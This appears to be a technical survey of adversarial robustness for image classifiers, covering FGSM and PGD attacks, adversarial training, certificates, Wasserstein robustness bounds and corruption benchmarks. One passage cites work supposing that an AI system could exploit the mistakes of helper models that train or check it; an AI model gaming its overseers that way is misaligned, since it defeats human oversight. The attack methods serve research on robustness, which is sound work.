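# Adversarial robustness as a means to reliability under distribution shift, smooth learned functions and better model-based optimisation

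## Why want an adversarially robust learner when there is no attacker?

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust to the extent that its answers stay correct when somebody alters its inputs in the worst way that a stated limit allows. Research on adversarial robustness grew rapidly from around 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too faint for a person to see could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Most work since then has treated this as a security problem, with an attacker and a defender.

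Some researchers want adversarially robust models for reasons unrelated to attackers. They hope that these models will be more reliable when the data in use differ from the training data, and that their outputs will not change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. They also point out that engineers use learned models as targets for optimisation, searching for the molecule or behaviour that a model scores highest. Such a search tends to find inputs that the model scores too highly.

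### Adversarial examples and perturbation sets

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda and gave it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. GoogLeNet classified it as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They then raised or lowered every number in the image by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

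A classifier's loss measures how wrong its answer is, and the gradient of the loss gives how much it would rise or fall if each input number went up a little. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient to move each number slightly in whichever direction raised the loss. This does so much damage because the small effects all push the output the same way and add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by ε·m·n. An image has many thousands of inputs, so the output can change a lot even when ε is small.

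An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model err. It can be an odd photograph, but in most experiments it is a slightly altered copy of a normal input. The experimenter chooses the perturbation set S, which contains every alteration δ that the adversary may make to an input x. Usually S is a norm ball, the set of all alterations whose size is at most some number ε. Size is commonly measured by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the input, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

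The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class image dataset, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Shifting every number by 8 is a change of size 8 in ℓ∞ and about 443 in ℓ2. Changing a single number from 0 to 255 is a change of size 255 in both norms, so the faint shift of the whole image is the smaller change in ℓ∞ but the larger one in ℓ2.

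A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy, for a fixed S, is the share that it still labels correctly after each input undergoes its worst alteration in S.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside a model, that make the average loss on labelled examples small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

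$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here (x, y) is an input with its correct label, drawn from the data distribution, L is the loss, and E is the average over all such draws. The inner maximum is an attack that finds the alteration that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the attacked inputs.

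One step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows, with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8. The program draws a batch of labelled images and moves each to a random point inside its norm ball. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then adds 2 to every number whose increase would raise the loss and subtracts 2 from every number whose decrease would. Any number that has strayed more than 8 from its original value goes back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the method's name, projected gradient ascent. In symbols, with Π for the projection and α = 2,

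$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

The program repeats this seven times. Then it holds the altered images fixed and moves θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on them, as ordinary training does with normal images. Each update therefore requires eight gradient computations instead of the one that ordinary training needs.

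It isn't obvious that this last step is legitimate, because the worst alteration depends on θ and the update ignores that dependence. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies the shortcut if the loss is smooth and the search has found a true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition quite holds for these networks, so they rely on experiment instead. The loss on attacked images fell steadily during training, and when they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around an image, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is decent evidence that the search doesn't routinely miss much worse alterations, though it can't rule out rare ones that gradients never lead to.

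The resulting network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% against the strongest attack tested. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so robust training lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what fraction of inputs an attacker alters. Assume the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong. The numbers above then put the break-even point at about 15% of inputs, and it would be higher if the ordinary network got some attacked images right. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a keynote lecture to security researchers, Goodfellow (2018) reported a break-even point of 7.1% from a similar calculation for another defence on ImageNet. When no inputs are attacked, the ordinary network is more accurate. Anyone who wants robustness without an attacker therefore has to show that it helps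 on inputs that nobody deliberately altered, or in a use of the model that clean accuracy does not measure.

### Measured robustness and certificates

The 45.8% accuracy was measured against twenty steps of projected gradient ascent. The same network scored 50.0% against seven steps and 56.1% against the one-step method behind the panda picture. A better search finds more errors, and testing with attacks can't show how far accuracy could fall. Robustness measured this way, usually called empirical robustness, is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

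A certificate is a proof that a model's answer cannot change anywhere within a stated perturbation set, or that its error cannot exceed a stated bound. Tsai (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness*, explains that any allowed alteration gives a lower bound on the worst loss, while a convex relaxation gives an upper bound. The relaxation replaces the complicated set of outputs that a network can produce from a norm ball with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If every point in the larger set gives the right label, no allowed alteration can change the answer. If some point gives a wrong label, the test is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that point.

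The distinction matters because empirical claims in this field have a poor record. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported. In many such cases the defence had only made the gradient useless to the attacker, and the errors were still there. Certificates don't have this problem, but they have a narrow scope. Those that Goodfellow surveyed in 2018 each applied to one norm ball and promised nothing outside it. (Another family bounds the average loss over whole data distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training data, which the next section takes up.)

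### Why norm balls?

Goodfellow, who helped to set the convention of limiting the adversary to small changes, did so because a small change should leave the correct label unchanged. He calls it a misconception that the limit is there because an attacker needs to go unnoticed.

To test a classifier, an experimenter needs inputs with known correct answers. A dataset covers almost none of the space of possible images, and paying people to label every strange image that an attack produces is slow and expensive. But if a photograph shows a panda, an image that differs from it very slightly also shows a panda, so the experimenter can reuse the label. The norm ball, whose radius is ε, contains the images close enough to the original for this to be safe. On this view, ε should be as large as it can be without risking a change in the true class, and ideally the test would cover every possible input.

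This also explains his preference for ℓ∞ with images. In the lecture he compares distances between digits in MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Leaving aside the 1s, the closest two digits from different classes in ℓ2 are a 4 and a 9, which are 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves a digit by 4.8 in ℓ2 but leaves it readable. An ℓ2 ball wide enough to contain that noise would therefore also contain digits of other classes, and copying the original digit's label to every point in the ball would mislabel some of them. In ℓ∞ the noise has size 0.3, while the closest pair from different classes is 0.76 apart. Goodfellow says the choice depends on the task. For malware, the natural set of alterations is every rewrite that preserves what the code does.

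Goodfellow called the norm ball a "toy game", useful for basic research and irrelevant to most practical security. Near the end of the lecture he lists reasons to study adversarial examples that have nothing to do with security. They might improve ordinary supervised learning. In the 2014 experiments, adversarial training cut the test error of an MNIST network from 0.94% to 0.84%, though Goodfellow describes the gains of this kind so far as temporary. They had already helped semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They might also help to explain human perception. The last item is model-based optimisation, the use of a learned model to find inputs that would score well in reality, an idea he elsewhere called a "universal engineering machine". He gives it half a sentence in the lecture, as one of several applications that "seem possible".

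He was gloomy about the test bench itself. He had hoped that something simple would win the toy game and also do well on points outside the norm balls. Instead, the best methods, including certified ones, won by optimising the test score directly, and the defences "do not generalize out of the norm ball".

Gilmer and colleagues attacked the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to break it inside its ℓ∞ ball. When they changed only background pixels, the network's accuracy fell to zero, although any person could still read the digits. In a cruder attack that used no knowledge of the network, they drew a line at a random angle across the image and needed a median of six tries to find an error.

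### The weak security case, and a different pitch

The same paper makes the strongest case that small perturbations were never much of a security problem. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes, and could not find a compelling one. In the stock example, an attacker doctors a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works every time. Malware authors can rewrite any part of a program that doesn't affect its function, and spammers compose their images from scratch, so neither has to keep changes indistinguishable.

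They also point out that an attacker can submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that raises the error rate on unaltered inputs makes this tactic more effective. In the CIFAR-10 numbers above, that error rate rose from 4.8% to 12.7%, so the attacker would find mistakes more than twice as often.

They advised researchers either to study realistic attackers or to present work on small perturbations as a contribution to core machine learning. Errors that an adversary finds by optimisation, they write, "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible". This is reasonable, but they don't say how much removing those errors is worth. A training method that removes errors on artificially altered inputs but adds errors on normal ones does not obviously improve the model. Goodfellow stated in the paper that he disagreed with parts of it. He thought that a standard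 test set poorly represents the conditions a model will face, so accuracy on it shouldn't be the final measure of a model. He also thought that work on small-norm perturbations was worthwhile basic research that might later bear on security.

### Testing for failures too rare to find by chance

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three common motives for this research: defending against attackers, measuring how far machines still are from human abilities, and testing worst-case behaviour. The paper includes a calculation to accompany the third.

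Suppose one system fails once in a billion random situations and another never fails. If a tester runs a million random trials on each, the chance of seeing a failure in the flawed system is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or just under 0.1%, so the two will almost certainly look identical. The tester would need nearly 700 million trials for an even chance of catching the flaw. An adversary who deliberately searches for the failure can find it much more directly. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary searches and finds nothing, that is strong evidence that no unforeseen randomness will make the system misbehave either.

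Random testing is even weaker for high-dimensional inputs than in the billion-to-one story, because the effects of many small random changes mostly cancel out, while the effects of deliberately chosen changes add up. In the 2014 MNIST experiments, networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversary's changes still got at least 86% of adversarial examples wrong. An adversarially trained network got 17.9% wrong.

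The argument is good as far as it goes, and it does not need an attacker, but the phrase "unforeseen randomness" is too broad. An adversary confined to a norm ball tests only inputs inside that ball. Fog, a new camera or a different hospital may produce inputs far outside it, and a failed search is no evidence about those. The search must also be strong, and the 18 defences were overrated because the attacks used to test them were too weak. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it means that no attack works, and experiments can try only some attacks. Finally, a successful attack shows that a failure exists but not how often it will occur. Someone who runs a system a few thousand times a year may not want to give up eight points of clean accuracy to avoid a fault that appears once in a billion uses.

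In response to the same difficulties, Gilmer and colleagues instead suggested that testers exclude whole families of alterations from training and measure accuracy on them. This is less ambitious than a worst-case search and harder to get wrong.

### The three arguments as premises and conclusions

The argument from distribution shift begins with a complaint that Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, a conference tutorial, raise near the start: people use models on distributions other than the ones they trained them on. Spelled out, it goes:

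1. The data a model meets in use differ from its training data in ways that nobody can list in advance.
2. Adversarial training keeps a model accurate under the worst alteration in its perturbation set.
3. The differences that arise in use either fall inside that set or are ones against which training on the set also protects.
4. So an adversarially trained model will stay more accurate in use than an ordinary one.

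Premise 3 is an empirical question. Goodfellow's 2018 verdict is evidence against it, but weaker evidence than it may seem, because he was describing attackers who search for the weakest spot outside the norm ball. Changes in weather or cameras aren't chosen to make the model fail, so a defence that fails against such attackers could still help with these changes.

The smoothness argument goes back to the 2014 paper, which Goodfellow and colleagues end by asking for training methods that make a model's behaviour "more locally stable".

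1. Inputs that are nearly the same should usually get nearly the same output, so a function that jumps between them is probably wrong somewhere.
2. Adversarial training penalises a model whose loss rises sharply within ε of a training example.
3. A function that has become flat around its training examples is also smooth at the other inputs where people will use it.
4. So adversarial training yields functions that are smoother where it matters and closer to the truth.

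This argument also depends mainly on premise 3. Researchers can check that premise by measuring how steep a trained function is away from its training points, for instance through its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. Premise 1 has exceptions, and how common they are depends on the task.

The optimisation argument rests on the fact that a designer looking for a good input climbs the gradient of a model's predicted score, much as an attacker climbs the gradient of the model's loss to find an input it gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. They had attackers in mind, but the description also fits the designer's search. The same worry appears in work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.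 *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that most alignment schemes depend on helper models to train or check a main system, and considers what happens if the main system can exploit the helpers' mistakes.

1. A search for the input with the highest predicted score favours inputs whose score is too high.
2. Those inputs are adversarial examples for the model, whether or not anyone intended to fool it.
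3. Adversarial training removes enough of these errors in the places where the search goes.
4. So designs and behaviours that score well on an adversarially trained model will more often be good in reality.

Premise 3 is again the one to test, and it is hard to satisfy because of the distances involved. Adversarial training corrects a model within ε of its training examples, but a designer who wants a molecule better than any in the dataset needs to search farther away.

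## What does adversarial robustness guarantee when the data change?

Only experiments can settle whether adversarial training helps against changes outside the perturbation set. For changes inside the set, there is a theorem that covers changes to a whole population of inputs. With a small extension, it also covers changes that move a few inputs a long way but leave most inputs unchanged.

### The distance between two distributions

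The theorem needs a measure of how far a distribution has moved. Think of the training distribution as a heap of earth and the new distribution as the same earth in a heap of a different shape. A transport plan lists how much earth goes from each spot to each other spot. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the earth travels under the plan that makes this average smallest. For distributions P and Q,

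$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')\big]$$

where Π(P,Q) is the set of all transport plans from P to Q, and d is the distance between two single points. A stricter version, W∞, looks at the longest trip in the plan instead of the average trip.

Suppose P puts half its probability on 0 and half on 1, while Q puts half on 0.1 and half on 1. Turning P into Q means moving half the probability by 0.1, so W₁ is 0.05 and W∞ is 0.1. The more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for this pair, because it compares the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same point, and P assigns none to 0.1. Photographs from a new camera almost never match old ones pixel for pixel, so such a measure is little use for comparing them.

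With labelled data, each point is a pair (x, y) of an input and its label. By the usual convention, the distance between two points is infinite if their labels differ, so an input keeps its label when it moves.

Distributionally robust optimisation means training a model for the worst distribution in some neighbourhood of the training distribution:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

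This looks much harder than adversarial training. The adversary now picks an entire distribution, and there are infinitely many to pick from.

### When every input moves at most ε

If the neighbourhood is a W∞ ball of radius ε, the two problems turn out to be the same one:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

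Mądry and colleagues minimise the right-hand side in adversarial training. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021) proves the identity for the ℓ∞ norm, and the same reasoning works for any norm.

The left side is at least as large as the right because the ball contains a distribution whose expected loss equals the right side. An adversary produces this distribution by moving every input to the worst point within ε of it. The distribution lies in the ball because no input moves farther than ε.

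The left side can't be larger. For any distribution Q in the ball, some transport plan pairs each input x′ from Q with an original input x that has the same label and lies within ε of it. The loss at x′ is then no greater than the worst loss within ε of x. Averaging over the pairs gives the inequality.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the identity implies that robust accuracy at ε equals the model's accuracy on the worst distribution reachable by moving each input by at most ε. Accuracy therefore can't fall below robust accuracy under any such shift, whether an attacker, a lens or the weather causes it.

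Putting a number on this guarantee requires a certificate, because attacks give only an upper bound. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% under attack, and the attacked images are themselves a shifted distribution, so the network's guaranteed accuracy under such shifts can be no higher than 45.8%.

### When inputs move a distance ρ on average

Fog or a dirty lens may change a few photographs a lot and barely change the others, so a limit on how far every input moves is unrealistic. Suppose instead that inputs move at most ρ on average, so that W₁(P,Q) ≤ ρ.

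Markov's inequality does most of the work. If more than a fraction ρ/ε of the inputs moved farther than ε, those inputs alone would push the average above ρ. So at most ρ/ε of them move farther than ε. Any other input still gets the right answer if the model was right everywhere within ε of where it started. Even if every long move causes an error,

$$\text{accuracy on }Q\;\ge\;\text{robust accuracy at }\varepsilon\;-\;\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}$$

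Suppose a model has robust accuracy 0.60 at ε = 0.5, and inputs move by an average of ρ = 0.1. At most a fraction 0.1/0.5 = 0.20 of them move farther than 0.5, so accuracy on the new data is at least 0.40. The guarantee falls to zero at ρ = 0.3, which is well below ε.

Without more information about the model, no one can guarantee accuracy above 0.40. Suppose that its clean accuracy is 0.90. The 30% of inputs that it gets right but not robustly could all lie very close to an error, and the robust 60% could all have their nearest error just beyond a distance of 0.5. An adversary could then flip the 30% with almost no movement and use the rest of its budget to flip another 20%, leaving accuracy at about 0.40.

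The guarantee is stronger if 0.1 is the root mean square distance instead of the plain average. By the same reasoning applied to squared distances, at most a fraction 0.1²/0.5² = 0.04 of inputs then move farther than 0.5, so accuracy is at least 0.56.

### Charging the adversary for movement

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, train models for shifts of bounded average size. Instead of fencing each input into a ball, they let the adversary move it anywhere at a price of γ per unit of transport cost c. The loss on an example becomes

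$$\phi_\gamma(x,y)=\max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,c(x,x')\big\}$$

For any γ ≥ 0, the worst expected loss over every Q within transport cost ρ of P is at most

$$\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P\big[\phi_\gamma(x,y)\big]$$

By the definition of φ, the loss at x′ is at most φ(x,y) + γc(x,x′), and averaging this inequality over the transport plan proves the bound. The bound is exact for the best choice of γ, but this is a duality theorem and is much harder to prove.

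The ρ/ε bound is a special case in which the loss is 1 for an error, c is plain distance, and γ = 1/ε. Then φ is 1 for inputs the model already gets wrong, and it falls linearly to 0 as the distance to the nearest error increases to ε. Rounding φ up to 1 for every input with an error within ε gives robust accuracy minus ρ/ε. Without the rounding, the guarantee can be much better. In the example above, suppose the fragile 30% have their nearest errors spread evenly between distances 0 and 0.5. Their average φ is then 0.5, so the bound on the error rate is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.45, and the guaranteed accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.55.

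Sinha and colleagues penalise movement by squared distance because this makes the worst point easier to compute. If the loss is smooth, and γ exceeds a limit set by how fast the loss's gradient can change, then the loss minus the movement penalty has a single peak, and plain gradient ascent finds it. Adversarial training with norm balls has no such guarantee, because finding the worst point in a norm ball is intractable in general for networks built from ReLUs, the units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. However, a high γ corresponds to a small ρ, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate robustness.

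A training step is otherwise the same as in adversarial training. The experiments use 15 gradient steps towards the peak, and Sinha and colleagues report that training this way takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

The first experiment used points in a plane, classified by distance from the origin, with 70% in the inner class. Ordinary training and the one-step attack method both gave lopsided boundaries. With smooth units, the new method gave a symmetric boundary that lay outside the true one. The outward shift makes sense if the data may move, because most of the harmful moves are those of inner points moving outwards. On MNIST, every method compared kept at least 99% accuracy on clean data. The new method matched or beat the others against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones, for which γ has to be so low that the theory no longer applies.

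### From the sample to the true distribution

All these inequalities hold for any distribution P, including a training set. But a guarantee about shifts away from 60,000 particular digits doesn't cover shifts away from the distribution the digits were drawn from. Sinha and colleagues extend the guarantee to that distribution by adding an error term that depends on how rich the class of models is, and the resulting bound holds with high probability. For a model with d parameters and n training examples, the term grows like √(d/n). With a million parameters and 60,000 examples, √(d/n) is about 4 before any constants, while the loss might range only from 0 to 1. They concede that such bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave the term out when they plot their certificate against measured performance.

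Yi and colleagues avoid counting parameters. Suppose that the loss near the training examples is stable, in the sense that the worst change in loss within a distance 2r averages at most κ. Their first theorem then limits the gap between the average loss on the training examples and the worst expected loss over all shifts with W∞ ≤ r. With probability at least 1 − β, the gap is no more than

$$\kappa+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/\beta)}{n}}$$

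Here M is the largest possible loss, d is now the number of input dimensions, and D is the width of the data in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. A companion theorem covers shifts whose root mean square size is bounded. Further results assume, among other things, that adversarial training can bring the worst-case training loss close to zero. Under these assumptions, the loss on shifted data is on the order of 1/√n + 1/T, where T is the number of training steps.

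The exponent makes this guarantee impractical. The proof divides the input space into cells of width r and needs enough examples to estimate what share of the data falls in each one. For CIFAR-10 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, d is 3,072, D can be as large as 3,072, and the usual r is 8/255. The exponent is then about 6.2 million, and the bound on the number of cells has more than 23 million digits, while the training set has only 50,000 images. Even if real photographs filled a region a hundred times narrower, the bound would have over 200,000 digits. The theorem does show that stability near the training examples is the right sort of condition, but it can't certify an image classifier. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) is more recent but has the same weakness, because its bound on the loss under attack at test time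 also depends on how many cells it takes to cover the space of examples.

Test data that played no part in training give a much tighter bound on the gap. The user fixes the model, runs a certifier (a program that proves answers stable within ε) on each test image, and counts the images with a correct and certified answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, with 10,000 independent test images the true share is at most 1.9 percentage points below the measured one, with 99.9% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels or parameters. If the measured share is 0.60, the example's guarantee drops from 0.40 to about 0.38. The terms above are enormous because they come from a bound that holds for every model the training might have produced, which a user with one finished model doesn't need.

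### Certificates from randomised inputs

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) certifies a model's accuracy under distribution shift without certifying any individual image. The method adds random noise to each input before passing it to the model, so two nearby images produce overlapping distributions of noisy images. If the overlap is large, the model's chance of being right can't differ much between the two original images, whatever it outputs for any particular noisy image.

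Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the chance of a correct answer differs by at most erf(t/(2√2·σ)) between two images a distance t apart, where erf is the error function. This bound is concave in t, so the average change over a transport plan is at most the bound at the average distance. A shift of average size ρ therefore lowers accuracy by at most erf(ρ/(2√2·σ)), which is 8 percentage points when ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5.

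The guarantee subtracts the 8 points from the model's accuracy on noisy versions of ordinary images. More noise makes the guarantee weaken more slowly with distance but usually lowers this starting accuracy. The method assumes nothing about the model and needs only one noisy copy of each image. Kumar and colleagues estimate the starting accuracy from a sample with a confidence bound, much as in the survey above. They report that 100,000 samples take about 25 seconds at 99.9% confidence.

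Some newer certificates concern a model's uncertainty estimates. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers, using held-out calibration data to set a threshold so that the set contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. This rate is guaranteed only if new data come from the same distribution as the calibration data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) handles a W∞ shift of size η by adding η to the threshold, separately from the finite-sample correction. As in the identity above, if no value moves by more than η, every value that was within the old threshold is still within the new one. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use a Wasserstein distance to bound how far the rate can fall. Their bound separates the effect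 of a change in the inputs from the effect of a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and they argue that the two usually change together in practice.

### What happens to the labels?

All the results so far, except the conformal ones, assume that an input keeps its label when it moves, which is easy to get wrong. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the error on shifted data is at most the original error plus ρ times a Lipschitz constant computed from the model and the loss, which would be a very convenient bound. The paper instead assumes that labels follow the same rule before and after the shift, so an input that moves gets the label that is right for its new position.

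The bound fails under that assumption. Consider a model that predicts "land bird" for every picture. Its output never changes, so its Lipschitz constant is zero, and the bound implies that its error rate is the same on every shifted distribution. But if the new photographs contain more water birds, it makes more mistakes. The bound fails because its proof compares the model's losses at two inputs as if both had the same label. If each input does keep its label when it shifts, the inequality is correct, though Kumar and colleagues point out that Lipschitz constants for deep networks are extremely large, which makes bounds of this type weak.

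The two assumptions agree as long as no input moves far enough to change its true class. Goodfellow gave this as the reason for keeping ε small, but covering the changes that people care about requires a large radius. No classifier can be robustly correct on both the 4 and the 9 in his MNIST example at an ℓ2 radius of 1.42, just over half the distance between them, because the two balls overlap and a point in the overlap can't have both labels. But the noise that left his digits readable was more than three times that size.

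Even a small change in the mix of classes makes the Wasserstein distance infinite, though it can hardly change a classifier's accuracy. If water birds go from 50% of the photographs to 51%, every transport plan from the old data to the new must turn some land birds into water birds, and the convention treats examples with different labels as infinitely far apart. We can fix this by letting a plan replace the labels of a share τ of the examples and subtracting τ from the guarantee along with ρ/ε. A shift of one percentage point in the mix then lowers the guaranteed accuracy by at most one point.

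That repair won't restore the guarantee when the class proportions stay the same but the settings in which the classes appear change. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites the Waterbirds dataset, in which the background usually matches the type of bird in the training data. In one of the paper's simulations of this problem, a misleading cue agrees with the label in 95% of the training examples and half of the test examples. If bird photographs shifted like that, at least 45% of them would need a different background, which changes most of the picture and would presumably move them farther than any reasonable ε. A guarantee of 0.60 would then fall to 0.15 at best.

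Pixel perturbations are a poor way to describe a change in which people or things appear in the data. If the groups are known, one can measure accuracy in each and reweight the results for the new proportions. This gives an estimate of the new accuracy rather than a loose worst-case bound, and it doesn't require adversarial robustness.

### How far away is a new camera?

Even for changes to the images themselves, which should suit the theory better, small differences across many pixels quickly add up to a large distance. Suppose a new camera brightens every image by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1) allows each number to rise by 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3 of the 255 levels. A 224-by-224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 numbers, so the same radius allows a rise of only about a third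 of a level, which is less than an ordinary image file can record.

The ℓ∞ norm suits brightness better, since brightening by 8 levels has size 8 however many pixels there are. But at 9 levels, a guarantee for ε = 8 no longer applies. The averaging argument doesn't help, because every image has moved by 9 and ρ/ε is greater than 1. That argument is useful when a shift changes a few inputs a lot and leaves the rest alone, but a new camera instead changes every image by a similar amount. It may also crop the scene differently or sharpen edges, and a small sideways shift of a detailed picture can greatly change many pixels.

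A user also has to know ρ. Two batches of photographs from the same camera have no pictures in common, so the Wasserstein distance between them is well above zero even though the source hasn't changed. If the data spread through d dimensions, this distance shrinks only at a rate of about n^(−1/d) as the number of photographs n grows. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the distance shrinks faster than the pixel count implies, but probably not fast enough to measure a ρ of 0.1 by comparing two batches.

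The obvious response is to measure distance differently. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, mention adversarial examples defined by how visible a change is to people, or by distance along the surface on which natural images lie. Kumar and colleagues show how much a better measure can help. They describe a colour shift by three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, where raising a number by 1 doubles the intensity of that colour. They then add the random noise to these numbers instead of to the pixels.

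A shift of 0.1 in the red number makes the red in a picture 7% stronger. Before any rescaling, this moves the pixels of a mid-toned CIFAR-10 image about 1.1 in ℓ2, more than twice the radius of 0.5 in the running example. The distance in colour space is only 0.1, so noise with σ = 0.5 guarantees that accuracy falls by at most 8 points. Kumar and colleagues also tried a version that gives the model only one randomly chosen colour channel. It certified 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under colour shifts of any size, presumably because rescaling a single channel cancels any change in its strength.

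These guarantees cover visible, natural changes, but they required someone to know beforehand that the colours would shift and to write down a formula for how. Kumar and colleagues offer no certificate for changes that nobody can list in advance, which are the changes that motivated the argument from distribution shift. They name weather, facial expressions and user preferences as harder cases for future work, and acknowledge that distances fixed beforehand may not suit these cases.

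A guarantee of this kind also doesn't establish which of two models will make fewer mistakes when the data change. An ordinary network may have almost no worst-case guarantee and still make fewer mistakes than a robust one if the change isn't adversarial. The guarantee is worth its drawbacks to a user whose accuracy must never fall below some level, but a user who wants the model that will do best next year has to measure how both behave under the kinds of change that actually occur.

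## Does worst-case robustness carry over to noise, blur and weather?

The easiest changes to measure are those a program can make to existing photographs. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built two standard test sets, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, by applying 15 common corruptions to test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Three add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), and four blur the picture (defocus, glass, motion and zoom). Four imitate weather or lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each comes in five severities, so one photograph yields 75 corrupted copies. The usual score is a model's average accuracy over all corruptions and severities.

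Almost all of these changes are far too big for the guarantees of the previous section. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured how far each corruption moves a CIFAR-10 image in ℓ2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The average distance ranges from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightening. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 would cover the average change from the mildest defocus blur, but not from any of the other 74 combinations of corruption and severity. If adversarial training helps here, its effects must extend well beyond the perturbation set.

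### Why errors in noise imply nearby adversarial examples

There is a geometric reason to expect worst-case robustness to carry over to one corruption, Gaussian noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) start with a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. They take an image on the correct side, at distance d from the boundary, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n numbers that make up the image.

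Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, since the rest slides the image along parallel to it. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however large n is. The classifier makes an error when this number exceeds d, so the error rate μ and the distance determine each other:

$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\qquad\text{and so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

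Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is 5.54 for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. So a classifier that withstands 99% of these random changes still fails against a deliberate change about 24 times shorter.

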